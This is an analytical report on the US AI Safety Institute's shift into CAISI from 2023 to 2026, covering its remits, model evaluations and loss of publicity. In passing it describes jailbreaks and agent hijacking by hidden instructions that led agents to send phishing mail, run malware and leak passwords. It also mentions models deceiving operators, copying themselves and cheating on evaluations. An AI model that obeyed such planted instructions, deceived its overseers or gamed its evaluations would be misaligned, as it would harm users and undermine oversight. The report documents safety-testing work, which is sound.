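| Adapt NIST's AI risk management framework to generative AI | 270 days |
| Adapt its guidance on secure software to generative AI | 270 days |
| Start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, such as in cybersecurity and biosecurity | 270 days |
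| Write guidelines to help developers red-team their models | 270 days |
| Work with companies that make DNA to order on screening their customers | 180 days |
| Report on ways to label and detect AI-generated content | 240 days |
| Issue guidance on the same subject | 180 days after that report |

American policy covered loss of control from the start, though only in a definition. It also covered bias, because Biden defined red-teaming as a search for flaws, including discriminatory outputs.

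Biden wanted NIST to help developers test their own models, and the largest developers had to report their results to the Commerce Department. None of NIST's tasks under the order required it to test a company's model itself, and the order did not mention a safety institute. The department announced one later that week, in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023), to support its new duties, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". The department itself therefore added testing, which later became the institute's best-known work.

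The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had been one of the main people at the White House behind Biden's order. Her head of safety, Paul Christiano, had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. The order came with no funding, and Congress provided $10 million in March 2024, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. With so little money and so many deadlines to meet, the institute could not have done much else at first.

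### The strategic vision of May 2024

Kelly's team had more room to set its own direction in the strategic vision it published on 21 May 2024. NIST said the vision rested on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. The institute's goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice, and support organisations that work on safety.

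Kelly explained the institute's approach in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank. She said that even developers did not always know why their models produced certain outputs, and that nobody was sure which safeguards worked best. The institute would therefore use research to design better tests and use the results to write guidance, which it would revise as the science improved. Like British ministers, Kelly expected safer products to encourage people to trust and use AI.

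The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that companies would follow the institute's guidance, which it could not enforce. Kelly relied partly on the companies' own wish to avoid accidents and partly on their customers. A bank, for example, could use the guidance to question a supplier before buying a model. That might work for faults that would hurt the bank, but the bank has little reason to ask whether the model would help someone make a pathogen.

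Neither of the two principles limits safety to one kind of harm, and the institute's early work ranged from biological weapons to faked sexual images. But Kelly decided that the institute would concentrate on the frontier models underneath AI applications, because regulators already had powers over uses such as lending and hiring. British ministers had divided the work in much the same way. Biden had promised to fight discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare, but this division left most of that work to other agencies.

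Kelly also judged which models were at the frontier by their new capabilities, not only by computing power, because some smaller models were beating larger ones on scientific tests.

### Guidance and the consortium

On 26 July 2024, 270 days after the order, NIST published its final guidance on generative AI and secure software, along with a plan for international standards. The institute also published a draft of its own, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices, and invited comments for 45 days.

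The draft covered cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and harm from faked images or recordings. The institute advised developers to manage these risks throughout a model's life, publish more about their tests and safeguards, and give outsiders a way to report incidents.

Work on AI-generated, or synthetic, content had a separate timetable. NIST published a draft report in April, and the institute released the final version in November. The report described ways to reduce impersonation, fraud and child sexual abuse material. This work probably had the broadest social scope of anything in the portfolio, and the institute did it largely because Biden had assigned it.

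To get outside help, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had created a consortium in February. It had more than 200 members at its launch (NIST, 2024) and 280 by July, according to Kelly. Members included AI companies, universities, civil-society groups, and health and financial firms. The consortium was to contribute to priorities from the order, such as red-teaming and watermarking, and by July it had task forces on subjects such as biosecurity and safeguards.

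A new body with $10 million could hardly have hired experts in all these fields. But the consortium also let the leading developers help write the guidance that others would use to judge them. The civil-society members provided some protection against this, but they had less technical knowledge of unreleased models.

### The National Security Memorandum and TRAINS

Biden gave the institute a second set of tasks on 24 October 2024, twelve days before the presidential election. This time he named it. In the National Security Memorandum, reproduced by the American Presidency Project, he made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing before and after release. Within 180 days it was to try to test at least two frontier models for their ability to:

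- help with cyberattacks;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- carry out malicious acts autonomously;
- automate the development of other models that could do these things.

Biden also wanted benchmarks and more guidance from the institute within 180 days, and a report to the president within 270 days and every year after that. The National Security Agency would run classified cyber tests, and the Energy Department would lead on nuclear risks. Both had to share their results with the institute.

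The memorandum still covered some of the wider harms. The new guidance had to address societal risks such as harassment and impersonation, and unclassified tests were to cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression "as appropriate". Biden set a deadline for testing whether models could help with weapons, but not for testing whether they discriminated, so a busy manager would put the weapons tests first.

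Divyansh Kaushik, a vice-president at the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, told FedScoop that the memorandum "takes a very, very broad view of national security". The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the institute set up in November and chaired, reflected that breadth. The taskforce included the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, ten national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. It covered critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities as well as weapons of mass destruction, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

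### The company agreements and the joint tests

The institute had already arranged access to models. Kelly said in July that all the leading frontier developers had committed to work with it on tests, but only Anthropic and OpenAI signed formal agreements the following month. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the two companies would give the institute access to major new models before and after release and do joint research with it on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart when suggesting safety improvements to the companies.

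The two institutes then tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests and discussed the methods and results with the other.

The evaluators tested the models partly with questions and partly as agents. For the agent tests, their software sent the model a task, a list of tools and a record of its previous steps. The model reasoned about the situation and proposed an action, which the software carried out in an isolated virtual environment. This repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. In the Sonnet exercise, staff first practised on a separate set of tasks and corrected problems with their prompts, so that poor prompts would not make the model seem less capable than it was.

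The scores below come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. "Best rival" is the highest score among the comparison models in that round.

| Test | Tester | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best rival | o1 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
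| Improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human improvement) | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Many of these differences are too small to mean much. On the American hacking test, Sonnet solved 13 of 40 challenges and its best rival 14. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) measured uncertainty by the standard error, which for Sonnet's score is about √(0.325 × 0.675 ÷ 40), or 7 percentage points. The result for o1 is a little more informative, because o1 solved three cryptography challenges that none of its rivals could.

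The two rounds are also hard to compare. The upgraded Sonnet was among the models compared with o1, yet the best score any of those models got for improving a machine-learning model was 49%, below the 57% Sonnet had reached a month earlier. The institutes may have changed the test or how they ran it. They also had to adapt their software because the early version of o1 had trouble using tools, and they warned that a better-optimised version might score higher.

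For biology, the American institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without tools, Sonnet scored well below human experts on every type of question tested except reading tables. With software for analysing biological data, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Tools helped o1 as well. Testing a model without tools can therefore understate what someone could do with it. The British institute did not publish its biology results.

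Both institutes also tested Sonnet's safeguards and routinely got past them, as the British institute had done with other models in May. They reported no safeguards test for o1.

The institutes had only short access to the models, so all these results were provisional. In the Sonnet report, they repeated the earlier British warning that such tests do not show whether a model is safe. They gave their findings to the companies before release, but NIST did not report whether either company changed its model in response. OpenAI mentioned the tests in its safety document for o1 but left out the results.

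Neither the Sonnet test nor the o1 test had a section on discrimination, privacy or freedom of expression, all of which Biden had named in the memorandum. The institute finished the Sonnet test before he signed it, so it was already concentrating on security-related capabilities. Experts at the National Security Agency and other agencies helped with the o1 test. As in Britain, much of the narrowing of the institute's testing happened before the government changed.

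### The international network

The institute's broader interests were more visible in its work with other countries. On 20 November 2024, the Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The United States chaired the network, and the other nine members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Kelly wanted the technical staff to agree on methods so that companies would not face different tests in every country.

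The meeting covered three topics: synthetic content, testing foundation models, and risk assessments for advanced AI. On synthetic content, the members adopted a joint research agenda, and governments and charities promised more than $11 million for research. On risk assessment, they agreed only on general qualities an assessment should have, such as being transparent and reproducible.

Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes had also led a trial test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. They tested its general academic knowledge, ability in several languages and tendency to make things up, according to NIST's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. They found that small differences in method could change the results, which matters when comparing scores across countries.

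Members could work together on these subjects more easily than on weapons, because any of them could download Llama and a test of academic knowledge reveals no state secrets. In February 2026 the network still had the same ten members, but it had replaced "AI Safety" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

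### Why the portfolio was easy to undo

Almost everything the institute did depended on decisions that a new administration could reverse without Congress. A president can cancel a predecessor's order or memorandum, and a commerce secretary can reorganise an institute that a predecessor created. The institute's agreements with companies were voluntary.

The memorandum gave the institute until April 2025 to produce its tests, benchmarks and guidance, and until July to deliver its first annual report. Biden's term ended on 20 January, so his successor would decide whether the institute did most of this work. Trump revoked the 2023 order that day, and soon afterwards directed officials to review everything agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025).

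Cancelling Biden's order did not abolish the institute, because the order had not created it. NIST had been doing AI research for years and could continue. The new administration could therefore keep the institute's staff and testing agreements but give it different instructions.

### The failed bills of 2024

Members of both parties saw the danger and tried to establish the institute in law. In April 2024, senators including Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act. The Senate commerce committee approved it by voice vote in July, a few weeks after the Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's order.

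Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, led the opposition. According to MeriTalk, he said the bill would write into law a "radical" institute controlled by White House political officials and people from large technology companies. He objected to the generative AI guidance that Biden had assigned to NIST because it discussed misinformation, environmental damage and bias. He did not object to the institute's interest in hacking or biological weapons. This suggests the broad harms in the portfolio were its main political weakness, although Cruz also opposed anything he saw as a step towards regulation.

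Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu sponsored a similar bill in the House that would also have renamed the institute. Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations wrote to Congress in October to support making the institute permanent. Companies had good reason to prefer voluntary standards from one expert body over a patchwork of rules. After the election, Obernolte was "highly confident" that at least part of the bill would pass, perhaps within the annual defence bill.

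Cruz and a few other Republican senators kept the measure out of the bills that Congress had to pass, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). The Senate bill reached the calendar on 18 December but never came to a vote.

Neither bill included dedicated funding, so a law would have protected the institute's duties without guaranteeing the means to carry them out. Legal duties would still have given the institute's supporters something to enforce, so Bill Foster, a Democratic member of the House AI task force, was too harsh when he told NOTUS that without more money the legislation was "just noise". Young planned to reintroduce the Senate bill in 2025 and told Axios he was "happy to call it something else".

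## What did the Trump administration drop, keep and add?

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The American institute remained in place but had no clear instructions, and the administration did not publish a new remit until June. Kelly, the director, left on 5 February, a year after her appointment. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that her departure left the institute's direction under Trump unclear. Nobody from the institute joined the American delegation to the Paris summit that month, where Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a WIRED story from March 2025.

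The institute's survival was in some doubt because Elon Musk's cost-cutting team had turned its attention to NIST, which fired dozens of employees. But Fortune (2025) pointed out that gutting the institute would not fit the views of Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, who had praised NIST's scientists at his confirmation hearing and said they understood AI.

### The new research agreements

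In March NIST rewrote its agreement with the institute's outside research partners. It removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". NIST also dropped the development of tools to label synthetic content and trace where content came from. It asked one working group for testing tools that would "expand America's global AI position".

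NIST added ideological bias and dropped unfair discrimination. Researchers can reasonably study either, but they are different problems. A model can lean left or right without treating men and women differently, and the reverse is also possible. Genevieve Smith (2025), writing for Tech Policy Press, criticised NIST's decision as an abrupt change from the previous agreement, which had encouraged researchers to identify discrimination in model outputs.

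Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit Eleuther, which worked with the institute, told WIRED that the changes came more or less directly from the White House. She was not surprised that the institute had to rewrite its plan "to continue to exist". If she was right, the institute adopted the new wording partly to survive, so the wording is weak evidence of what the staff wanted to study.

WIRED's reporter was unsure whether the wording would change much of the research. The institute's published tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had not covered discrimination, so the wording probably changed little of its work on that subject. Dropping synthetic content was a bigger change, because the institute had published a report on it only four months earlier. Elsewhere at NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory kept testing how well software detects deepfakes, according to GovCIO's *As Agentic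 AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*.

### Lutnick's new remit

Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that censorship and regulation had been imposed "under the guise of national security". He said the centre would instead evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping commercial systems secure.

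The table sets his statement against Kelly's 2024 strategic vision and the tasks in Biden's National Security Memorandum.

| Subject | Under Biden, 2024 | Lutnick, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Make AI safe so that people can benefit from it | Harness and secure commercial AI |
| Research | Advance the science of AI safety | Measure and improve the security of AI systems |
| Guidance | Spread good safety practice | Security guidelines; help industry write voluntary standards |
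| Outside bodies | Support organisations that work on safety | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
| Dangerous capabilities | Cyber, biology, chemistry, autonomous malicious acts, automated AI development | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyber, biology and chemistry |
| Wider harms | Harassment, impersonation, privacy, discrimination | None listed |
| Foreign models | Not a main task | Compare with American models; look for backdoors and foreign influence |
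| Foreign rules | Agree on common test methods | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" |

Lutnick kept much of the security work, including the three main weapons-related subjects, the voluntary agreements and the cooperation with defence, energy and intelligence agencies. He dropped the wider harms and the word "safety", and his examples no longer included models that act autonomously or build other models.

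The phrase "demonstrable risks" seems to exclude speculation about future systems, but not all work on loss of control, since a tester can demonstrate in a laboratory that a model deceives its operators or copies itself. It would not obviously exclude discrimination either, which is among the easier harms to demonstrate because researchers can measure it in products already on sale. Lutnick must have used another criterion as well, most likely national security.

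The duty to resist foreign regulation was new, and it gives the centre a reason to keep some test findings private. If the centre found that an American model readily helps with cyberattacks, a foreign regulator could cite that finding to justify new rules, which the centre would then have to argue against. The British institute also has conflicts of interest, but it has not been asked to oppose other governments' regulation of the companies it tests.

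### The Action Plan

The White House gave the centre a much longer list of tasks on 23 July 2025, in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan contains more than 90 recommended actions, and over 25 of them name NIST. The main ones for CAISI, from the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) and the summary in the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), were these:

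- Evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and keep the tests up to date.
- Study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and publish the results "as appropriate".
- Help intelligence agencies collect information on foreign frontier projects.
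- Work with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, on interpretability, control and resistance to attack.
- Help write guidelines for federal agencies that want to evaluate AI themselves, and hold meetings on evaluation at least twice a year.
- Help American developers protect their technology from hackers and insiders.
- Help write security standards for data centres that handle military and intelligence work.
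- Help prepare for AI incidents and share information about threats to critical infrastructure.

Curl's list of the plan's actions by agency also includes a duty to assess the vulnerabilities and foreign influence that adversaries' AI could bring into American infrastructure.

The DARPA item is surprising after Lutnick's statement. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and control are both kinds of alignment research, so the White House had put such research back into the remit within two months. It justified this on military grounds, arguing that commanders cannot safely rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict, particularly where lives are at stake. LawAI, a group of legal researchers, welcomed these items and thought each would probably help make frontier AI more secure.

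But DARPA was to lead that programme, and CAISI was only to collaborate on it. When NIST showed its advisers in March 2026 how its work matched the plan, it did not mention the programme. The plan may therefore have committed the government to more research on control without changing CAISI's own portfolio much.

The White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework did not specifically mention misinformation. In March 2026 NIST still listed the revised framework as future work.

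### What NIST told its advisers

Andrew Kane, CAISI's chief of staff, was one of the officials who briefed NIST's committee of outside advisers on 27 March 2026. The slides from NIST (2026) give the centre five focus areas:

- Support the spread and adoption of AI throughout the American economy.
- Shape the international environment to support the adoption of American AI.
- Track competition between the United States and China.
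- Support the secure deployment of American AI.
- Protect American AI from adversaries.

The focus areas do not include the harm that a dangerous American model might do to Americans. From this list alone, a reader would conclude that the centre had become a trade and competition office.

But the same presentation describes CAISI's daily work as testing models' general abilities, their usefulness for cyber, chemical and biological attacks, and their resistance to hijacking. CAISI was also running "rapid-fire" evaluations of Chinese models. It still chaired the TRAINS taskforce that Kelly's institute had set up in 2024, and still had agreements giving it access to frontier developers' models before and after release. It could also get companies to waive their terms of service so that its staff could try to break a model's safeguards.

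### The first DeepSeek evaluation

The centre published its first large evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, staff tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), some public and some private.

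In the security tests, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

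DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. One American model was 35% cheaper on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini.

In the announcement, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The scores below support his claim on some subjects but not others. They are percentages of tasks solved, taken from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a follow-up in which the centre added another Chinese model.

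| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
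| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |

DeepSeek V3.1 was at least 30 points behind the best American model on the two hacking tests and about one point behind on general knowledge. It beat Opus 4 in science and mathematics, and it beat gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, on four of these six tests.

### Was the evaluation fair?

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the evaluation a "political hit piece". He has a stake in the matter because he develops open models, including some without the usual refusals, but several of his objections deserve an answer.

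His main complaint was that NIST had mixed up two ways of using DeepSeek. The company's app sends users' data to China, but people who download the weights and run the model on their own computer send nothing. He also stressed that NIST had found no backdoors or spyware in the weights, an important correction for anyone who took the findings as proof of espionage. But running a model locally does not protect it from hijacking. If an agent reads an email with hidden instructions and follows them, the attacker can get the user's passwords wherever the model is running.

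Hartford also objected to the private benchmarks, which outsiders cannot reproduce. This is a real drawback, though the British institute accepts it for some of its own tests. His complaint that NIST had left out other open models was only partly right, since NIST included gpt-oss but not Llama or Mistral.

I think his best point—that NIST looked for Chinese political bias and not American—needs no technical argument at all.

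In March, the administration had asked the institute's partners to reduce ideological bias. Testing every model on questions sensitive to either government would have served that purpose better than the chosen test. The Action Plan called for that test, so the choice reflects what the White House wanted to know more than what CAISI's staff could measure.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

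In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. NIST described it as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The scores are slightly better than that description suggests. Kimi gained nothing on Cybench but almost 14 points on CVE-Bench, and it had the highest score of any model on SMT 2025.

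The censorship results depended on the language. Kimi agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when testers asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An American company using Kimi in English would see much less censorship than the Chinese figure suggests. Few people were using Kimi. A month after release, it had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had at the same stage.

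The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, was more careful about method. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. To get one figure from many tests, CAISI borrowed a technique from school examinations, item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. The probability that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

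p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12.5 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
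|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Overall score | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

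DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro roughly level with American models released two months earlier. The model did worse on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including the private software test. Perhaps DeepSeek chose flattering benchmarks, or the model had seen similar questions in training. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, which makes it less likely that staff picked ones that an American model would win.

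The eight-month figure depends on how CAISI combined the scores. It gave each of five subjects equal weight, so V4 Pro's weak results on a single hacking test and a single reasoning test counted heavily. CAISI had also estimated the hacking score from only some of the test's tasks. But V4 Pro was also several months behind in the British institute's later hacking tests, so CAISI does not seem to have invented the lag.

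This time CAISI also reported a result in DeepSeek's favour, finding that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, V4 Pro's cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI published no censorship or hijacking results with this evaluation.

### Guidance on testing

The centre's guidance also moved towards measurement. The 2024 draft on misuse advised developers on managing dangerous capabilities. In January 2026 CAISI published a draft for people who run automated benchmarks, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers how to choose a test that suits the question, run it, and analyse and report the results. The centre acknowledged that such tests cannot answer every question, but thought them useful to organisations short of time or expertise.

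NIST later published NIST AI 800-3, which recommends that evaluators state the statistical model behind their results, and NIST AI 800-4, which reviews the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release. CAISI was also preparing guidelines to help developers prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. This work is more about protecting American companies than protecting their users.

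Some broader questions remained, but as questions about measurement. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, listed problems that the centre wanted researchers to work on, including how to tell whether AI helps people carry out laboratory work, how much safeguards change real-world outcomes, and how to involve the public in assessments. A researcher on societal impacts could have written much the same list in 2024, but would probably have referred less often to American innovation.

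### Standards for AI agents

CAISI's largest new line of work was on AI agents. In January 2026 it asked the public how to secure them and received about 400 submissions. In February it started a wider programme, described in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The programme supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on agent security and identity. Staff also planned meetings on barriers to adoption in industries such as health, finance and education.

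These standards are voluntary but may become mandatory in practice. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to comment early, before the standards began to influence procurement requirements and bank supervisors.

The research behind this work began before the Trump administration set the institute's new remit. In January 2025 the institute described its first experiments on agent hijacking, for which staff had built a copy of an office software suite and filled it with thousands of realistic files. They later added a system that generates attacks, improves the most successful ones and measures how much effort it takes to defeat each model. CAISI used this method, developed for safety research, to study competition by comparing American and Chinese models.

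The centre also worked with the British institute, the security company Gray Swan and several developers on data from a public hacking competition. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against each, according to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. More capable models were not consistently more secure, which agrees with the British institute's findings on safeguards.

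### The international network

The international network that Kelly's institute helped start also lost "safety" from its name, but the administration kept using the network. CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST reported that the areas they agreed on reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft on benchmarks.

NIST's stated aims for the network now included countering "authoritarian influence" and reflecting American values. The technical content was less political, because testers in Kenya or Japan need to know how to run a benchmark properly regardless of American aims.

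### Counting the publications

NIST's news list, research blog and evaluation pages show 16 items under the CAISI name from June 2025 to 1 May 2026. The December 2025 write-up on cheating and the post that introduced it, Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, count as one item.

| Kind | Items | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of Chinese models | DeepSeek (2025), Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 |
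| Guidance and measurement science | AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4; list of open questions | 4 |
| Cheating in evaluations | Write-up; follow-up post | 2 |
| Agent security and standards | Request for comments; standards programme; competition study | 3 |
| Agreements and joint work | American developers; OpenMined, a non-profit; the government's purchasing agency | 3 |
| International work | The network's areas of agreement | 1 |
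| Evaluations devoted to an American model | None | 0 |
| Discrimination or synthetic content | None | 0 |
| **Total** | | **16** |

Chinese models account for three of the 16 items, fewer than guidance and measurement science. But those three are the only evaluations of particular models. In late 2024 the institute published two such evaluations, both of American models.

The count gives a short notice about an agreement the same weight as a long technical evaluation, and it excludes tests that CAISI kept private. Someone could also reasonably classify the competition study as an evaluation. These limitations would not change the two counts of zero.

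### Continuity or replacement?

When Lutnick renamed the institute, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quoted him as saying that the focus on vulnerabilities and model evaluation showed that innovation and security went together. Carvao (2025) disagreed a month later, arguing that the focus had moved from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness.

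Carson was mostly right about the testing. The centre kept its taskforce, its access to companies' models and its work on cyber, chemical and biological risks. Its research on cheating even addressed a problem that matters for alignment. It also published a study in which attackers hijacked every frontier model they tried, which a government that wanted only to promote American AI would have had little reason to do.

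Carvao was closer to the truth about accountability. Under Biden, the institute published what it found when it tested two American models before their release. From June 2025 to May 2026, the centre published American models' scores mainly for comparison with Chinese ones. It may have been testing American models just as thoroughly in private, but the public learned less from it than before about how dangerous they were.

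In May 2026 NIST renamed the old safety consortium the NIST AI Consortium and gave it six task groups, with more emphasis on innovation and adoption. NIST said it was "restarting" one of the groups, on chemical and biological security. Even in security, therefore, at least some of the outside work had lapsed, on a risk that Lutnick had named as a priority. Another group, run with an intelligence research agency, was to study misinformation and the effects of bias in language models, so that intelligence analysts could use the models with confidence.

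## What happened to the American centre's publications and independence in 2026?

A month after CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Trump put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of testing how well advanced models can hack. In his order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), he told them to consult NIST, among others, but did not mention CAISI.

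| Work | Who leads | NIST's part |
|---|---|---|
| Classified tests of hacking ability | Treasury, NSA, CISA | Consulted |
| Deciding which models are "covered frontier models" | Director of the NSA | None stated |
| Voluntary early access to those models | Treasury, NSA, CISA | Consulted |
| Clearinghouse for software weaknesses | Treasury | None stated |
| Unclassified tests of national-security risks | CAISI, under its 2025 remit | Houses CAISI |

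A "covered frontier model" is one whose hacking abilities pass a threshold that the agencies are to set. Its developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and the public may have to wait longer. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a licensing system.

Biden had also left classified hacking tests to the NSA, but he had told it to share the results with the institute. Trump's order does not require this. CAISI was still supposed to be industry's main point of contact, so a developer with a powerful new model now had two places to take it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, listed this as unsettled. Trump had not made clear which organisations should do technical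 work such as building the benchmarks, or what resources they would have.

CAISI formally kept its other subjects, because the new tests cover hacking and not biology or chemistry. It also kept its voluntary agreements. Developers may doubt how voluntary any of this is, since the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the same briefing.

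### The halt in publication

A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story and described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

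The administration does not seem to have published or explained the instruction. When the Associated Press asked about the centre in November, the White House did not answer its specific questions, according to the story on ABC News.

The reported reason, putting the order into effect, is only partly convincing. It would explain silence about the new classified tests, but it does not obviously explain why reports on unclassified ones stopped. Officials may have feared that detailing what an American model can hack would help attackers. That worry hardly applies to Chinese models that anyone can download, which were the only models CAISI had published evaluations of.

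The centre had already become less open in May, when the Commerce Department removed part of its website describing CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. The department gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

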